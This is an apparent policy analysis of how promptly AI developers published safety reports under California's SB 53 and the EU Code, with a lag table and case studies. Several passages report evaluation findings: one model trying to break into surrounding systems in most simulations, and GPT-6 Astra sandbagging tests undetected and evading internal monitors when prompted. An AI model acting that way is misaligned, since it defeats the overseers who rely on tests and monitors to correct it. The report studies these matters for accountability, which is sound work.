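| Model | First announced outside access | General release | Safety report | Lag from first access, in days | Lag from general release, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Not given | Not given | 19 November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | Not given | Not given | 18 December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
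| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | About 19 February 2026, or 12 February if Deep Think already ran on it | About 19 February 2026 | About 19 February 2026 | 0 or 7 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | None planned | 7 April 2026 | 0 | Does not apply |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | Not given | 19 May 2026 | Not given | Unknown | Unknown |
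| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 26 June 2026, to about twenty partners | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026; fuller version 9 July | 0 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations | Not given; planned for the following days | 3 September 2026 | 0 | Negative, if OpenAI kept to its plan |

"Not given" means only that the table lacks the date, which the company may well have published. The table leaves out several important releases, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but this isn't evidence that their reports were late. Five of the eight rows are OpenAI's, so the table can't support a conclusion about the whole industry.

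The OpenAI dates come mostly from the company's own pages, including the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*. The date for Mythos Preview comes from the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, which describes a 244-page card for a model that Anthropic didn't intend to release to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the release date for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The table needs two release dates because a model can reach some users before others, as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI first gave it to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, when the limited access began. With Deep Research in 2025, it had waited until the wider launch.

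Some of the findings came out even earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that the model had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses for its own safety decisions. It also reported that Astra had discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws during a test. OpenAI promised a system card at launch, and published it when the model launched two days later.

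The table uses the dates of first access that companies announced, but outsiders can't rule out earlier use, such as use of GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's "alpha" customers. The table excludes access by outside testers, such as the company Gray Swan, which helped OpenAI measure how well Astra resists attacks, because California's law generally excludes it too.

A model can also be released more than once. According to Quartz (2026), an export control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from general availability, and Anthropic had reinstated Fable 5 by 9 July. The publication lag should be measured from the original release, when customers first needed the information. California's law would probably not require a new report if Anthropic brought the same model back unchanged.

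### Deep Think and the model card a week later

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website.

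When the group asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied. Google later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along.

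The timing and the large gain make this plausible but don't prove it. The comparison is also unfair, because one score is from a special reasoning mode and the other is from the ordinary model. The previous Deep Think version's score would be a better baseline.

If Gallagher is right, people used a new model for seven days before Google published a report on it. California's law had been in force for six weeks, so Google missed the deadline if the model exceeded the compute threshold. If Google is right, the case resembles that of Alder, the hypothetical developer that let an existing model reason for longer, and it is unclear whether California required a new report.

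Google could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing the results of its further evaluations on 12 February. It had promised in its safety framework to reassess models after a "material increase in performance", and its reply suggests that it did so, although users couldn't read the results.

### What a comparison with 2025 can show

The 2026 dates are better than those of early 2025, when OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 23 days after the first sale and decided not to write one for GPT-4.1. For the 2026 releases in the table, OpenAI published no report after the release. It also treated a preview for about twenty partners as enough reason to publish, although in 2025 it had argued that sales to $200-a-month subscribers were not enough.

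But three releases are very few. If OpenAI would publish on time for three releases in four without any law, it would publish three on-time reports in a row about 42 per cent of the time. At nine releases in ten, the figure would be 73 per cent. How often OpenAI published on time before the laws is hard to estimate, but it had already published some reports on release day.

Google and xAI had the most room to improve, but the table gives no lag for any xAI release and only one for Google, which is disputed. Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview on time, but this is weak evidence of change because Anthropic was already known for publishing promptly.

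There is also no suitable comparison group of companies outside the rules. The largest American developers all sell their models in California, and most also sell in Europe. A company below the compute thresholds might be exempt from the strictest rules, but its models are weaker and attract less scrutiny, so a difference in how promptly it publishes could have many causes.

Developers also came under other pressure to publish during this period. Quartz reported that on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary framework that called on companies to let federal agencies check powerful systems before launch. A company that prepares evidence for such a check has already done much of the work for a public report. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave OpenAI a further reason to publish promptly, since customers and officials would have noticed if its next major model had no report.

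The models were also more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to strengthen safeguards before releasing Astra, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to do so. OpenAI says it also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The company would have needed a written account of its tests and safeguards for its own decisions, regardless of what California required.

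### Trackers and studies of testing

No published work measures punctuality. The closest is Watchtower, a tracker run by The Midas Project that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group compares what companies promised with what they released, and sometimes asks the company for an explanation. This is a good way to find suspicious cases such as Deep Think, but a list of violations can't show how often companies published on time.

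*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, uses system cards to work out how long outsiders tested models before release. The evaluator METR received OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before launch. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, although OpenAI launched it on 13 May. A report published on the launch date couldn't have covered the last six weeks of that testing. These timelines help explain why a report published on time may lack detail, but the post doesn't give how long after launch the reports were published.

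The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The grades combine too many judgments to show whether a particular report was late. Mistral signed the whole European Code but came last, which suggests that agreeing to a reporting deadline is weak evidence of a company's safety in general.

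To measure properly whether developers publish their reports on time, researchers would have to list every release above a chosen threshold, including those nobody complained about, and record the date of first outside access separately from the date of general release. They would also have to save the first version of each report, because companies revise them.

### Reports that changed after release day

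OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in its first month. The card has a public change log, so readers can see what the 3 September version lacked.

On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to say more about the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. One test gave the model a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had tried to break in during 56 per cent of the simulations, while Astra never tried. OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model will behave reliably in other settings. It also clarified how the test related to Astra's training and to the attack on Hugging Face, details that affect how much weight a customer should give to a perfect score.

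On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. A hospital that used the first version of the card to compare models on release day would have relied on figures that OpenAI replaced 19 days later. California's law doesn't require health scores, so the error wouldn't make the Californian report late or incomplete.

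OpenAI also added to the GPT-5.6 card after publication. The additions on 3 August, 25 days after general availability, were tests in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red tried to hijack the models with hidden instructions. That month OpenAI also wrote a separate card for an update to the model, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, with its first dedicated tests for users under 18.

Despite these revisions, publishing on release day and logging later corrections is better than waiting for final results, which would leave a company's first customers with no report. But a lag of zero then applies only to the report's first version. Astra's medical scores, for example, were effectively 19 days late.

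### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day, 5 February 2026. Within five days, critics were using the card to accuse the company of breaking California's AI safety law. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards required by the company's own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

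The disputed safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with a "High" rating in cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the new system card.

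The critics didn't accept that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, argued that OpenAI should have either updated its plan before the release or admitted that it hadn't followed it. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording clear. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

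OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also limited. The company told Fortune that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, whose results its internal experts had confirmed. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI seems to have been less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It gave the model its cybersecurity rating as a precaution, but accepted imperfect tests as enough to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

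OpenAI published its clarification separately from the framework, so someone who read only the framework on 4 February couldn't have known how the company would interpret it the next day. If the clarification materially changed the framework, Californian law gave OpenAI 30 days, until 7 March, to publish the changed version and explain why it had changed. OpenAI said the meaning had never changed, in which case it had nothing new to publish.

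The dispute continued in July, after the Hugging Face attack, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented protections against misalignment in models it used widely inside the company. The attorney general's office had declined in February to confirm or deny any investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the suit California filed in November is based on older laws.

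### OpenAI's framework between January and May 2026

California required large developers to have a published safety framework from 1 January 2026. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Californian law, but published it only in May. The company doesn't appear to have said publicly which document served as its framework between January and May.

OpenAI's legal framework under SB 53 was very probably the Preparedness Framework, which it had already published. In February, both the company and its critics relied on their readings of that document's wording when they argued about compliance with the law. If the Preparedness Framework wasn't its legal framework, OpenAI had none for at least four months, which would be a clearer violation than anything the Midas Project alleged about GPT-5.3-Codex.

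But OpenAI didn't write the Preparedness Framework for this law. OpenAI acknowledges in its May document that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said it included practices beyond current legal requirements.

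This arrangement may have reduced how much of OpenAI's policy the attorney general can enforce. In February, breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework would probably have broken the law. Since May, OpenAI could argue that only the Frontier Governance Framework is legally binding and that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary again. The attorney general could answer that OpenAI describes the two documents as covering its practices together.

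Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary promises earlier, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy just before the Californian law took effect. Gallagher criticises the legal document as much thinner because it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. A company that keeps its detailed promises in a voluntary document can put less in its transparency report and still have a complete one.

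xAI's experience shows why a company might prefer vague promises. In August 2025 it published a framework with a clear limit, under which it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because xAI had made both the limit and the score public. If it had published only one of them, critics would have had much less to work with.

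### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had described risk tiers in its May framework but gave none in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the GPT-5.6 general release or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it again called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements. Forlini found it unclear why OpenAI hadn't published the tiers.

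The framework supports parts of both positions. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it some room not to use them. But it also wrote, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It committed to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch, but didn't expressly promise to include a tier number.

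SB 53 separately requires OpenAI to summarise its assessment results. If a framework sorts results into tiers, the natural way to summarise a result is to give its tier. OpenAI could also comply by describing the same result in other words, so whether the complaint holds depends on what else the cards contained.

| Risk in the May framework | Tiers that OpenAI defined | Closest finding in the system cards |
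|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | "High" for GPT-5.6 and "Critical" for Astra |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | "High" for GPT-5.6 in biological and chemical risk |
| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI calls its approach exploratory | No equivalent rating |
| Loss of control | Three, still exploratory except for self-improvement | GPT-5.6 below "High" for self-improvement; tests of Astra's ability to evade monitoring |

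The allegation is weak for cyberattacks. OpenAI's definition of Tier 3 is almost identical to its definition of "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework. Both cover a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A reader who knows that Astra is "Critical" can therefore infer that it is in Tier 3. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself, which suggests that it is in Tier 2.

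The complaint about manipulation is also weak, because OpenAI defined no tiers for it. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation either, so manipulation matters mainly for the European Code.

The omission matters for loss of control. California's law covers this danger, but the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess it. The rating for self-improvement covers only one way people might lose control of a model. A model could evade its developer's monitoring without being able to improve itself.

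OpenAI did publish relevant evidence in the card for Astra. It reported that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. It also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions, and OpenAI obtained most of the worrying results by instructing the model to misbehave.

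Those results seem close to the line between Tier 1 and Tier 2 of the May framework. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations that testers set up, while a Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of an expert human on complex tasks and can *reliably* evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra's evasion might count as reliable in some tests and not in others. OpenAI's experts are well placed to judge this, but readers can't tell from the card whether they did or what they concluded.

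This gives the attorney general two possible cases. If OpenAI never reviewed the loss-of-control tier before releasing Astra, it may have failed to follow its framework. If it reviewed the tier but didn't publish the result, it may have failed to summarise an assessment. The card's findings on evasion would be a reasonable defence in the second case, but not in the first.

The GPT-5.6 preview and general release involved the same three models, so counting two violations seems easier to defend than counting three, unless OpenAI substantially changed the models in the thirteen days between the two stages.

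OpenAI could have answered much of the complaint by adding a short table to each card. It logged four more changes to the Astra card between 14 September, when Fortune published the allegation, and 29 September, but none added risk tiers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law only requires a company to follow rules it chooses for itself. On that view, OpenAI could have dropped the tiers from its framework and explained why, so keeping them without reporting them was an avoidable mistake.

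### European Model Reports

The missing tiers may be in unpublished documents. In its May framework, OpenAI wrote that it records its risk assessment results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it equates with California's transparency report, and "also" publishes details in system cards. If OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier, the tier may appear in the confidential version for the AI Office. That would help European supervision but wouldn't meet California's transparency requirements.

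Outsiders can see which companies signed the Code. They can also read OpenAI's May framework, which serves as the public summary of its European framework and names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in Europe. They normally can't see when a company submitted a Model Report, whether it asked for extra time, or whether it left anything out.

If OpenAI first supplied Astra in the EU on 3 September, its Model Report was due that day. With the Code's extension, OpenAI could have sent the full report as late as 24 September. The public system card shows that OpenAI had written up many of its tests by 3 September, so it could probably have met the earlier date. But the card doesn't show that OpenAI sent anything to the EU's AI Office.

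A late system card wouldn't prove that a Model Report was late, either. Google could have given the AI Office a full account of the updated Deep Think on 12 February and still published nothing new for a week. The table of publication lags therefore measures compliance with California's deadline, and for models below California's threshold it shows only developers' usual practice.
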